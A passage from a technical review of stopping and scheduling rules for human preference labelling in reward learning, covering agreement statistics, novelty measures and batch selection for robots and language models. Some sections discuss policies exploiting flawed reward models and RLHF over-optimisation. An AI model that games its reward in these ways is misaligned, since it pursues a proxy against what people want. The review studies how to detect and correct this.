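Here $A_o$ is the share of examples on which the models agree, and $A_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters when one category is rare. Two models that each put a random 5% of texts in a category would agree on 90.5% of all texts by chance.

*Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2015) describes a 2009 rule that stops active learning once kappa has been above 0.99 for three calculations in a row.

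A reward model can be treated as a classifier that predicts which of two clips a person will prefer. Suppose the stop set contains 2,000 unlabelled pairs of Walker clips. If the order within each pair is random, each model picks the first clip about half the time, so $A_e$ is 0.5. Two models that agree on 1,980 pairs have a kappa of 0.98, which is too low to stop, because they have to agree on at least 1,991.

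A kappa of 0.99 is a demanding standard for neural networks. If the system trains each new reward model from fresh random weights, successive models will disagree on some close comparisons even when the labels haven't changed, and kappa may never get that high. A developer could check this by training two networks on the same labels. If their kappa is only 0.95, there is no point in waiting for 0.99.

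The size of the feedback sessions also matters. Once the reward model has settled, the rule needs three more sessions to confirm it. With 140 queries per session, as in PEBBLE's largest Walker runs, confirmation takes 420 labels, or 30% of the budget. With five queries per session, it takes 15. But five labels are unlikely to change a network much even when it is far from fully trained, so very small sessions can make an immature reward model look stable. Comparing models that are, say, 50 labels apart would make the test less dependent on session size.

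This kind of rule could help when a fixed budget is much too large, as in Hejna and Sadigh's Cheetah experiment, provided the reward model's predictions settle around the time the policy stops improving.

### Choosing the clips to check

The stop set has to resemble the examples the model will meet in use. *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) warns that if the set is biased, agreement on it may be weak evidence of agreement elsewhere. A large random sample usually prevents this for a collection of texts, but when a policy keeps changing, a sample that was representative at the start soon goes out of date. For example, Walker's reward models would quickly agree on every pair of leans between 0 and 5 degrees, and labelling would end too early.

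The system could avoid this by building a new stop set from the policy's latest clips each time. Kappa measures agreement between two models on the same pairs, so the system would need to keep a copy of the previous reward model and run it on the new clips too. *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* describes a similar arrangement, in which both models classify the examples that are still unlabelled in the current round.

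Like ensemble disagreement, kappa can miss shared mistakes. Even on fresh clips, it can be 1 when successive models make the same mistake.

Stability also can't be used to decide when to resume labelling. Once labelling stops, the reward model stops changing, so there is no new model to compare with the old one. Information gain, by contrast, can rise again when the policy produces a new kind of clip, even if no one has answered another query. A system that uses kappa to decide when to stop would therefore need a separate trigger, or occasional random queries, to restart labelling.

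### Ending a fit without ending labelling

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) uses a similar-looking rule to decide when to stop each round of reward model training, rather than when to stop asking for comparisons. Its method, LEOPARD, learns from comparisons and from demonstrations of good and bad behaviour. Each time LEOPARD updates the reward model, it trains until the loss changes by less than 10% from one step to the next, three times in a row, and then returns to training the policy.

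LEOPARD uses a stopping condition to decide how long to train on the labels it already has. The total number of new labels is fixed and divided evenly between rounds, eight in the experiments. Brown and colleagues use a stopping condition because the mix of comparisons and demonstrations changes during training, so no single number of training steps suits every round. They also cap training at 256 passes through the smallest source of data, a limit they say it rarely reaches.

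The condition is easy to meet. If the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.47, 0.44 and 0.415, each drop is about 6%, so training stops even though the loss is still falling steadily. Brown and colleagues say this balances learning from a small amount of data against overfitting to it.

LEOPARD beat its rivals on all four tasks when it had both comparisons and demonstrations, but these results don't isolate the effect of the stopping condition, since LEOPARD always used it. Variable-length training was also tested on a rival method, AILP, against training for a fixed 1, 2, 4 or 8 passes in each round. It gave AILP's best score on a spacecraft-landing task and its worst on a four-legged robot task.

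A low training loss also doesn't mean that the system has enough labels, because a reward model can fit 20 labels almost perfectly and still predict people's other preferences poorly. The kappa test compares successive reward models, so the system should fit each of them to a similar standard. If one trains for much longer than the next, their predictions may differ because of the training rather than the new labels.

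### Limits on what more labels can add

Kappa shows how much the last few labels changed the model's predictions. Ishibashi and Hino (2020) instead derived an upper bound on how much the next label could change a model's expected error. They used a statistical test to decide when the bound was small enough to stop active learning, the general name for training in which the system chooses what to ask about.

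Their bound depends on how far a label shifts the probabilities of the plausible models. For a reward model, if the system measures this shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the average shift over the possible labels equals the information gain.

Individual shifts vary a lot around that average. In the example with two possible leans, a second reply that matches the first shifts the probabilities by only 0.10 bits, while one that contradicts it shifts them by 0.74. The average, 0.211 bits, is the query's value in the table. A single small shift is therefore weak evidence that labelling should end, because the next reply might cause a much larger one.

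Looking only one label ahead can also make the system stop too early. After one reply for 10 degrees, the system would choose 10 degrees. A second matching reply wouldn't change that choice, and a conflicting reply would only produce a tie. One more label therefore wouldn't make the choice more accurate on average, but continuing until one answer leads by two replies raises the chance of being right from 90% to 98.8%.

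A safer limit considers all future labels together. No plan, even one that adapts to the replies, can provide more information than the remaining entropy, $H(\omega)$. If $H(\omega)$ is less than the cost of the cheapest query, no further labelling is worth its cost. This argument doesn't assume that the queries are fixed in advance, so it also holds in the counterexample, where the remaining entropy is 0.569 bits and a query costs 0.47, so the system wouldn't stop.

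It also handles the example with two leans correctly. After two matching replies, 0.095 bits of uncertainty remain, so the system would stop if a query cost 0.1 bits and continue if it cost 0.05. The original rule stopped too soon in the second case.

The same limit can be calculated in units of reward, so that knowledge counts only if it affects behaviour. After two matching replies, there is a 1.2% chance that 10 degrees is the wrong lean. If the wrong lean would lose 2 points of reward, even knowing exactly what the person wants would raise the expected reward by only 0.024 points. Developers may find it easier to decide whether that gain justifies another few seconds of someone's time than to decide how many bits would.

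The drawback is that uncertainty can remain even when no available query would reduce it. When the system is choosing between the straight line and the curve, and Walker still leans less than 5 degrees, one bit of uncertainty remains but any query would barely reduce it. A system that used only the safe limit would keep making useless queries.

Using both tests avoids this. The system can pause when no available query is worth its cost, and check again when the policy produces new clips. It should release the labellers for good only when the remaining uncertainty is too small to be worth resolving. For Walker, the labeller would get no queries while the robot leans between 0 and 5 degrees, but would stay on call until the robot had tried leaning 10 and 20 degrees.

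## Can falling diversity of behaviour show that it is time to stop?

To keep a labeller on call until Walker has tried a 20-degree lean, the system has to detect the lean. It could compare new clips with those people have already judged. While the new clips look like the old ones, further labels mostly repeat what the reward model has learned, so the system can stop requesting them.

*Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (2021) sorts the usual stopping rules for active learning into those based on accuracy, confidence and stability. It doesn't list diversity, but at least one published method uses diversity to decide when to stop in a related problem, teaching a robot which behaviour is unsafe.

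### A published rule for safety labels

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a method called RLSF, in which the developer supplies the robot's reward and the system has to learn which states are unsafe. An evaluator watches a whole attempt at the task and then marks each part of it as safe or unsafe. Each label judges one clip rather than comparing two, but the system still has to decide when to ask for labels.

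RLSF counts a state as novel if no similar state has appeared in a labelled attempt. It tests similarity with SimHash, a technique that turns a list of measurements, $s$, into a code of $n$ plus and minus signs:

$$\phi(s) = \text{sgn}(As)$$

The matrix $A$ contains random numbers drawn once at the start. States with the same code count as the same state. Each round then has four steps:

1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts at the task.
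2. For each attempt, the system counts the states whose codes have no labels yet.
3. If there are at least $e$ of them, the evaluator labels the attempt, and the system records all its codes as seen.
4. The system retrains its model of what is unsafe, then the policy.

Step 3 updates the record after every labelled attempt, so if ten attempts in a batch contain the same new states, the evaluator sees only one of them. (The printed algorithm has the novelty test backwards, asking for codes that already have labels, but the text makes the intention clear.)

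RLSF has no label budget or preset schedule. It collects fewer labels as the policy settles, and none in a round with no novel attempts. Labelling restarts automatically if the policy changes, because the system checks every new attempt.

Chirra and colleagues compared this rule with two fixed schedules. One was uniform, and the other reduced the number of queries in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the round. They paired each fixed schedule with two ways of choosing attempts, at random or by the entropy of the model's predictions. The fixed schedules had 2,000 queries, and RLSF used about 1,950. The decreasing schedule beat the uniform one, entropy beat random choice, and RLSF beat all four combinations.

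The result is encouraging, but each version ran only three times and a program gave the labels. RLSF also controlled both when to ask and which attempts to show, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A test of timing alone would use the same number of queries as RLSF in each round but choose the attempts at random.

Chirra and colleagues' decreasing schedule is steeper than the one in B-Pref, which may explain why theirs succeeded while B-Pref's did no better than a uniform schedule. Over ten rounds, a $1/t$ schedule puts 34% of the queries in the first round, compared with 20% in B-Pref's ten-session Walker runs.

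The average number of labelled attempts ranged from 647 for a swimming robot to 7,892 for a robot avoiding obstacles. Each attempt at the obstacle task lasted 1,000 time steps, and the evaluator labelled every step, for a total of about 7.9 million labels. A person working nonstop at one label per second would need three months to provide them.

SimHash can also miss a change in behaviour, because it compares the directions of two lists of measurements and ignores their size. Doubling every measurement, for example, leaves the code unchanged. If Walker's lean were the only measurement, every forward lean would have the same code, and RLSF would miss the change from 5 to 20 degrees. Real robots have many measurements, so a missed change is less likely.

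The length of the code also affects how often the system asks, because a longer code makes more states look new. Two states whose directions differ by 10 degrees have the same code 56% of the time if the code has 10 signs, but only 6% of the time if it has 50.

### Measuring how new a clip is

One candidate is state entropy, the spread of states that PEBBLE rewards during exploration. Lee and colleagues define it as

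$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s)\right]$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the policy visits state $s$. That probability is hard to calculate for a robot, so systems usually estimate entropy from the distance between each state and its nearest neighbours. If each state has $d$ measurements and all the distances halve, the estimate falls by $d$ bits.

Entropy measures how much the policy's states differ from one another, not how much they differ from the labelled states. Suppose Walker stops swaying between 0 and 5 degrees and holds a steady 20-degree lean. Nobody has judged a 20-degree lean, but the fall in entropy would still suggest that it is time to stop querying.

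The distance to the nearest labelled segment avoids this mistake. The system first reduces each segment $\sigma$ to a short description, $b(\sigma)$, such as Walker's average lean, speed and height. It then averages over the $n$ clips in the current session:

$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \in \text{labelled}} \lVert b(\sigma_i) - b(\sigma_j) \rVert$$

*E2R* (2022) searches for varied ways for a robot to grasp objects. It measures novelty similarly, as the average distance from a clip to its closest neighbours in such a space of descriptions.

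A pair of clips can be unlike any that people have compared, even if each clip is familiar. For example, people may have judged many slow walks and many fast ones without comparing a slow walk with a fast one. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) chooses queries using both the model's uncertainty and the distance from each candidate pair to the nearest labelled pair.

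A third measure sorts clips into clusters and counts how many clusters contain labelled clips. *FARPLS* (2024), a tool that helps people label robot clips, tracks how many pairs a person has labelled from each combination of clusters. Ten clusters give 55 combinations, including pairs from the same cluster. A count like "50 of 55" is easy to understand, but it depends on how finely the system divides the clips. If the clusters are broad, a 20-degree lean might be grouped with other forward leans.

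### A worked example

We could adapt RLSF's rule to preference queries by ending labelling when the mean distance $D$ levels off. The following rule is built from these parts. It is not a published method, and its data are invented.

After an opening batch of labels, the system holds regular feedback sessions. In each one, it measures the distance from the session's clips to the nearest clip labelled earlier:

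| Session | Mean distance | Fall since the last session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.45 | 2% |

If the rule stops after two successive falls below 5%, labelling ends after session 6. With a threshold of 15%, it ends after session 5.

Suppose the distance stays at 0.45 in session 7, but in session 8 Walker starts to lean 20 degrees and the distance jumps to 0.90. Nobody will judge the new behaviour if labelling has ended for good. If the system has only paused its queries, it can resume them when the distance rises, say, 20% above its level at the pause.

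Labelling then restarts in session 8. If the distance falls to 0.60, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.47 over the next four sessions, the 5% rule pauses again after session 12. With 100 queries per session, the 5% rule uses 1,100 labels after the opening batch and the 15% rule uses 1,000, compared with 1,200 if labelling had never paused. The savings are small because the new behaviour appeared soon after the pause.

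The program must treat a rise in distance separately from a small fall. If it checks only whether the fall is below 5%, it will wrongly count a rise from 0.45 to 0.90 as a reason to stop, because that rise is computed as a fall of −100%.

A subtler problem is that the rule can end labelling while behaviour is still changing steadily. If Walker leans 5 degrees further in every session, its clips are always 5 degrees from the nearest labelled ones. This distance doesn't fall, so the rule ends labelling after session 3, although every session has shown something new.

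The number of measurements in the description also affects when the 5% rule stops. If the policy doesn't change and its clips are spread evenly over the space of descriptions, the distance to the nearest labelled clip shrinks roughly in proportion to $m^{-1/d}$, where $m$ is the number of labelled clips and $d$ is the number of measurements. If the opening batch is also as large as each session, the rule stops after session 12 with two measurements, but after session 3 with twenty, because even doubling the number of labelled clips then reduces the distance by only 3.4%.

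A better test would compare $D$ with the distance between clips from the current policy. The system could take as many of the policy's clips as there are labelled clips, then measure how far other clips from the same policy are from their nearest neighbours in that set. If the nearest labelled clips are about as close, the policy is probably doing nothing new. If Walker's own clips differ by 1 degree but the nearest labelled clips are 5 degrees away, the policy is clearly doing something new. This test detects steady change and depends less on the number of measurements.

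### Does variety make queries more useful?

Experiments on query selection give some evidence about whether unfamiliar clips are worth labelling. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared several selection methods on Quadruped, with ten runs of each. Coverage-based selection, which spreads queries out so that no candidate pair is far from a chosen one, did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. Selecting the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about worked better than either.

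A hybrid method, which found uncertain pairs and then chose a varied set from them, also did worse than selecting by uncertainty alone. Lee and colleagues also measured how often a simulated teacher declared ties. Uncertainty-based selection produced more ties than the other methods but still led to higher returns. A varied batch of queries with clear answers can therefore be less useful than a batch with more closely matched pairs.

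These results are a reason not to treat variety as a measure of information. They don't test the stopping rule directly, because coverage-based selection compared the candidates only with one another, not with the pairs people had already labelled.

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts diversity to better use, in choosing queries. Its method favours clips that the current policy is likely to produce, drops pairs for which all its reward models predict the same winner, and ranks the rest by ensemble disagreement. It then groups similar queries into clusters and asks a person about one from each.

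DUO chooses the number of clusters with the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when another one would make them only slightly tighter. The number of clusters also sets the number of queries, so DUO is partly an adaptive schedule. If 100 candidate queries fall into 30 clusters, DUO makes 30 queries and saves the rest of its budget for later.

Saving labels for later seems to help. On Quadruped with 1,000 labels, DUO came close to a policy trained on the true reward. Feng and colleagues extended the labelling schedules of five rival methods to last about as long as DUO's. All five improved, though DUO still did best. Part of DUO's advantage in the original comparison therefore came from spreading its queries over a longer period.

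DUO also used fewer labels on a task in which a robot arm opens a door. It learned faster than the other methods and reached a similar final success rate with about 2,760 labels, while they used almost the whole budget. The budget is 5,000 in the text but 4,000 in the chart, so DUO left either 45% or 31% of it unused. Feng and colleagues didn't report how the other methods would have done with 2,760 labels.

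Removing DUO's three features in turn showed that each had helped. One person also used DUO and PEBBLE, with 150 queries each, to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up.

The clustering step compares the latest candidates with one another and ignores earlier labels, so it isn't a stopping rule. If the policy keeps producing the same ten kinds of query, the system can keep asking ten questions per session. A stopping rule would have to check whether people had already answered similar questions.

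### Which differences should count?

In DUO, Feng and colleagues describe each query by the predicted difference in reward between its clips at every time step, rather than by what the robot does. A robot can fall over in countless ways, and they warn that a measure based on its states may favour "many diverse bad trajectories". Under DUO, two queries about very different falls can count as the same.

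The clustering step works only as well as the reward model. With Walker's mistaken linear reward, $\hat r = 1.5x$, comparing 0 with 5 degrees and comparing 15 with 20 degrees both give a predicted difference of 0.75. It would treat these comparisons as the same query, although the person would give opposite answers. Including Walker's lean in the description of each query would distinguish them.

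Similar clips also don't always get the same feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected feedback from 50 people on three games. For each game, it picked eight clips and paired each with the most similar clip at least 100 time steps away. The clips in each pair were nearly identical, but people often gave them very different feedback. People gave a running score rather than comparing clips, so their feedback may have been less consistent than preference labels would be.

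Repeating a query can be worthwhile if people answer inconsistently. In the earlier example with two possible leans, the person saw the same pair of clips each time, so the distance to the nearest labelled pair was zero after the first reply, but a second reply was still worth 0.211 bits. A diversity rule should therefore not end querying until each kind of clip has several labels.

### When a policy settles on the wrong behaviour

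A policy's behaviour also becomes less varied when it learns to exploit a mistake in the reward model. The Pong players that Christiano and colleagues trained on early labels repeated the same shots in endless rallies. A stopping rule based on low state entropy would end labelling in such cases, when human correction is most needed.

Distance to the nearest labelled clip is safer, because an exploit looks new when it first appears. But it fails if the exploit resembles behaviour that people have already judged. Suppose every labelled clip shows Walker hopping on one leg. People can choose the better hop, but they can't express a preference for walking on two legs. Once the hops look alike, the rule ends labelling while Walker is still hopping.

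*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows a policy getting stuck in this way. The paper compares its method, PB², with QPA, Hu and colleagues' method of asking only about recent clips, in a simple navigation task. After four queries, both methods had learned reward models that favoured the upper left of the map. After 20 queries, QPA was still stuck there, while PB² had found a way to the area with the highest true reward.

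A diversity rule would probably have ended QPA's labelling early, and that might have done little harm, since the later labels didn't get it unstuck. There was little left to learn from the clips, but the reward model was still wrong. The system needed queries about different behaviour, and neither stopping nor continuing would have supplied that behaviour.

PB² produces different behaviour by training three policies at once. One simply maximises the learned reward. The other two maximise

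$$\hat r(s, a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ is another network's estimate of the probability that policy $i$ produced state $s$. The second term rewards a policy for visiting states that the others don't. It applies only while the policy's predicted return is at least 90% of the first policy's, so the policies can't earn it by behaving badly. People then compare clips from different policies.

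These are the average returns on two navigation tasks over five runs, where higher (or less negative) is better:

| Task | Labels | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 4 | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| 2D navigation | 10 | −127 | −112 | −165 |
| PointMaze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| PointMaze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 |

PB² isn't always better. QPA overtook it on 2D navigation with ten labels, and PB² was behind on PointMaze with eight. Results also varied a lot between runs.

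PB²'s advantage was clearer when the simulated teacher answered at random on clips whose returns were within 10% of each other. In that setting, PB² reached about 750 on Walker, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With a perfect teacher, PB² and QPA did about equally well. This suggests that variety helps partly by giving people clips they can tell apart.

PB² collects labels until a fixed budget runs out. Adding a stopping rule based on diversity would be awkward because the system copies the first policy into the other two after every feedback session, so diversity drops each time regardless of what the system has learned from people. The rule would have to measure diversity at the same point in every cycle, after the policies have had time to diverge.

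### When variety means nothing

Behaviour can also stay varied without giving people anything new to judge. PEBBLE and DUO train their policies with an algorithm that encourages some randomness, so two clips of the same walk are never identical. If queries ended only when the distance between clips reached zero, they would never end. In the worked example, they end when the distance levels off.

Changes in the surroundings are harder to handle. If a robot's measurements include the positions of moving obstacles, the same behaviour can produce new states every time. In Chirra and colleagues' benchmark tests, tasks with obstacles took between 3,368 and 7,892 labelled attempts, compared with between 647 and 3,939 for tasks that only limited the robot's position. Obstacles may partly explain the difference, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

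Leaving obstacle positions out of the description would reduce unnecessary queries, but it would also hide whether the robot had started passing dangerously close to obstacles. The developer has to decide in advance which differences people might care about.

### Combining diversity with uncertainty

Using ensemble disagreement as well as distance might seem to solve both problems. The system could ask for labels if either measure is high, or only if both are:

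| What the policy is doing | Far from labelled clips? | Models disagree? | Ask if either is high | Ask only if both are high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a well-judged walk | No | No | Stops correctly | Stops correctly |
| Walking as before among new obstacles | Yes | No | Wastes labels | Stops correctly |
| Trying a new lean that all the models overrate | Yes | No | Asks correctly | Misses the error |
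| Hopping on one leg, like every labelled clip | No | No | Misses the error | Misses the error |

The new obstacles and the new lean produce the same measurements, so no rule that uses only these two measures can tell them apart. Requesting labels only when both measures are high misses the lean and lets Walker fall over. Requesting them when either is high catches the lean, though it wastes some labels. It is therefore safer to end labelling only when both measures are low.

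The two measures may also fail together. Driss and colleagues tested a version of PB² that gave each policy its own reward model instead of rewarding the policies for being different. The reward models quickly became similar, and the policies did too, so this version did no better than QPA. Low disagreement is therefore weak support for a diversity rule when one policy has produced all the clips.

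### Checking after labelling has stopped

The system can use a few labels to distinguish harmless variety from a real problem. When a new cluster of clips appears, the system could ask people to label 20 pairs from it. If the reward model predicts all 20 labels correctly, its error rate on that cluster is probably below 14%, since a model with a higher error rate would do so less than 5% of the time. The system can then treat the cluster as familiar. If several predictions are wrong, it should start a full session.

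This doesn't help with the hopping Walker, because no new cluster appears. The system also needs occasional audit queries about behaviour the policy isn't currently producing, which can come from older clips. Pairing the latest policy with an earlier one, as Wu and Sun do, could reveal that Walker used to move in a way people preferred.

Another option is to create clips for people to judge. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes ReQueST, which generates four kinds of imagined behaviour: some that its reward models score differently from one another, some that they score very highly, some that they score very poorly, and some that is unlike anything people have labelled. It also favours behaviour that is realistic according to its model of the environment.

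The high-scoring clips would be especially useful for Walker because, with its straight-line reward, they would show people a 30-degree lean before the policy tried one. Producing these clips would be much faster than waiting for the robot to learn the lean, but it requires a simulator or a good model of how the robot moves.

Audits can also find good behaviour that the reward model underrates. Chirra and colleagues point out that a policy avoids regions the system wrongly classifies as unsafe, so it never collects the labels that would correct the mistake, whereas it does visit regions wrongly classified as safe, where people can correct the error. They suggest this as one reason their policies became too cautious when the system kept only its most recent labels. In preference learning, a policy similarly avoids whatever the reward model underrates, so a rule that relies on new behaviour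 appearing may never detect it.

Auditing can take little of a person's time. Suppose labelling pauses after 200,000 steps of a million-step run. Five audit queries every 20,000 steps would add 200 labels, or about 10 to 17 minutes of work at Christiano and colleagues' rate. Asking 20 queries every 80,000 steps would add the same number of labels in ten sessions instead of 40, but problems could go unnoticed for four times as long.

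If an audit finds a problem, the system has to resume labelling and train the policy long enough for its behaviour to change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies the similar task of using preference labels to correct a reward function that is already wrong. Its labels compare whole attempts instead of short segments, which could also help with audits because an endless Pong rally may look normal in a one-second clip.

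## How are rounds of labelling timed and ended for language models?

Developers train language models on comparisons much as they train robots, but each preference query shows a prompt and two candidate answers instead of two clips. The reward model gives each whole answer a single score.

Labelling is timed differently for language models than for smaller systems. Training a new policy is expensive, and labels come from an organised workforce that needs a steady supply of work. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, point out that at this scale many people must label in parallel, and the model can't be updated after every label. Labels therefore come in rounds. People label a large batch, developers retrain the reward model and then the policy, and the new policy writes answers for the next batch. The schedule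 sets the number of rounds, their size and the time between them.

Anthropic updated its 2022 assistant with new human labels on a fixed schedule, about once a week. Meta also used a fixed schedule in 2023, collecting labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches. According to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Anthropic wanted to correct reward models that were unreliable at high scores, where they had little data. Meta wanted its reward model to stay accurate on the answers each new version of Llama 2 produced.

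Many open models are now trained on AI-generated labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 among the models trained on answers that another language model had judged. Instead of using a judge, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 paired answers from a small and a large model of the same family and assumed that the large model's answer was better.

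### What repeated rounds fix

As Walker leaned further, its learned score kept rising while its true reward fell. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this over-optimisation.

Wolf and colleagues tested whether further rounds of labelling prevent it. They used a small language model as the policy, even smaller reward models, and a much larger reward model to supply the labels in place of people. Each of four rounds added 1,000 labels on answers from the latest policy. They used KL divergence, in nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits), to measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

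After one round of labelling, the policy's true reward collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. After four rounds, it was still positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds, and gains shrank after the third.

Training the reward model on all the labels so far worked best, but by the fourth round that meant using 4,000 labels instead of 1,000. Training on only the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first round, so fresh answers help even when the number of labels stays the same. Wolf and colleagues didn't test a single round of 4,000 labels, so the experiment can't show whether four rounds of 1,000 are better.

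They also compared ways to start each new policy. Restarting from the original model every round was the most reliable. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it couldn't recover from its earlier over-optimisation, and its average true reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. But restarting discards the previous round's policy training, which takes a lot of compute for a big model.

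The next round of labelling could start when KL divergence reaches a set threshold, much as a fall in policy likelihood could start one for Walker. The right threshold would be hard to choose, because the figure of 200 nats comes from one small model and people's true reward isn't available to check it against. Wolf and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance and didn't test a trigger.

### Filling a large batch without repeats

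A system that chooses all 320 queries at once, rather than one at a time, scores them before any replies arrive, so it can fill the batch with near-copies. For example, if the most informative query concerns a post about a break-up, twenty similar queries may score almost as highly, even though a reply to one would make the rest much less informative.

BAL-PM, the method that Melo and colleagues propose, adds a reward for variety. It repeatedly picks the query with the highest

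$$U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, H(X \cup \{x\})$$

Here $U$ is the information gain from comparing answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$, estimated from the disagreement among several small networks on top of a frozen language model. $H$ is the entropy of the prompts already chosen, $X$, together with $x$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The system estimates this entropy from the distances between prompts in the language model's internal representation. It updates $H$ after every pick, so a second post about a break-up scores lower once the first is in the batch. It updates $U$ only when the labels arrive.

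Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Choosing comparisons by information gain alone did no better than choosing them at random. Only about 70% of the prompts in the information-gain batches were distinct, and some prompts were picked more than ten times. BAL-PM's batches had almost no repeats. To predict people's preferences equally well, BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice on other Reddit posts and about 68% fewer on news articles. All the labels came from Reddit, so the 68% measures transfer to a new kind of text.

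BAL-PM's label savings count only the roughly 24,000 labels used for training. They leave out a separate set of 33,083 labelled pairs that it used to decide when to stop fitting the networks after each batch. A developer starting with no labelled data wouldn't have that set.

BAL-PM stopped collecting labels after a preset 75 rounds of 320 labels each. Its entropy term lost influence as it ran out of new kinds of prompt, but the method did not use this decline to decide when to stop.

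### Smaller rounds

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, choose a batch with a score from the statistics of experimental design. Like REGIME, they describe each pair by the difference $v$ between the two answers' features, and look for a batch that covers many directions. The features come from the reward model's last hidden layer. They also weight each pair by how unpredictable the reply is:

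$$\left|\, \sum_{i} v_i v_i^\top\, \hat p_i (1 - \hat p_i) \,\right|$$

The bars denote the determinant, and $\hat p_i$ is the reward model's probability that a person prefers the first answer. The weight $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is 0.25 when the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and about 0.01 when it gives either answer a 99% chance.

Very similar answers have a small $v$, so this score doesn't simply favour close calls. With a single feature of weight 1, the score is highest at a reward gap of 2.4, where the model is already 92% sure of the reply. Entropy is highest at a gap of zero. Shen and colleagues compare an obviously mismatched pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which gives little information about how good either player is.

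In each round, they drew 500 prompts and 20,000 possible comparisons between answers to those prompts. They selected a batch of comparisons, used an existing reward model to label it, and retrained their own reward model. They compared eight selection methods, including random choice, entropy and an information-gain method, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts with three language models. They judged each reward model by how well it ranked 500 answers to a test prompt, and by the true reward of the answer it ranked first. Their score and a variant that also counts earlier labels gave the best and most stable results.

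They tried 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels per round. The most important finding for scheduling is that their two methods learned more from the same number of labels when the rounds were smaller. The other methods showed no clear pattern. Retraining took only a few minutes, so they recommend small batches and frequent updates.

That advice depends on how quickly people can return labels. Collecting 10,000 labels takes ten rounds of 1,000 or 80 rounds of 125. At one round a week, the first plan takes ten weeks and the second about a year and a half.

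The experiment also trained no policy and updated only the reward model between rounds, using a fixed collection of ten answers per prompt. A developer could therefore run many small labelling rounds for each expensive round of policy training. Shen and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and the labels per round in advance, so their method has no rule for when to stop either.

### Rounds with an AI judge

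An AI judge makes very small rounds practical. ActiveUltraFeedback uses just 64 prompts per round, and with the roughly 60,800 prompts in its main dataset that comes to about 950 rounds. Each has five steps:

1. Thirty language models answer every prompt in the batch.
2. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicts each answer's reward and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 answers.
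4. A large language model scores both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The higher average wins.
5. The system retrains the ensemble on the labels so far.

Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for finding pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. Suppose answer A has a predicted reward of 2, give or take 0.5, B has 0, give or take 0.2, and C has 0.5, give or take 2. The gap between A and B could be as large as 2.7, but the gap between A and C could be 4, so DeltaUCB compares A with C even though C's predicted reward is higher than B's. DRTS draws a random plausible reward for every answer and picks the answer with the highest, then draws again and picks the answer with the lowest.

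They used each finished dataset to train a policy directly with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, averaged across four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer.

| Rule | Which two answers it picks | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
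|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst, after judging all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a small Qwen model, one from a large one | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose result is most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | Two that are both likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | Likely best and likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

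DRTS and DeltaUCB are the only rules that do well in both columns while requiring judgments of only two answers per prompt. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labels collected with these rules beat policies trained on 60,000 randomly chosen labels.

The system reduces the number of labels needed, but not the total cost. It generates 30 answers for every prompt and discards 28, leaving about 1.7 million unused answers over the whole dataset. That makes sense if each label takes an expert's time, but less so with a judge that can score around 12,000 samples an hour.

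ActiveUltraFeedback stops when it runs out of prompts. Every prompt gets exactly one comparison, even when the system could already predict the result, so the selection rule does not affect the number of labels collected.

### Stopping when every preference is settled

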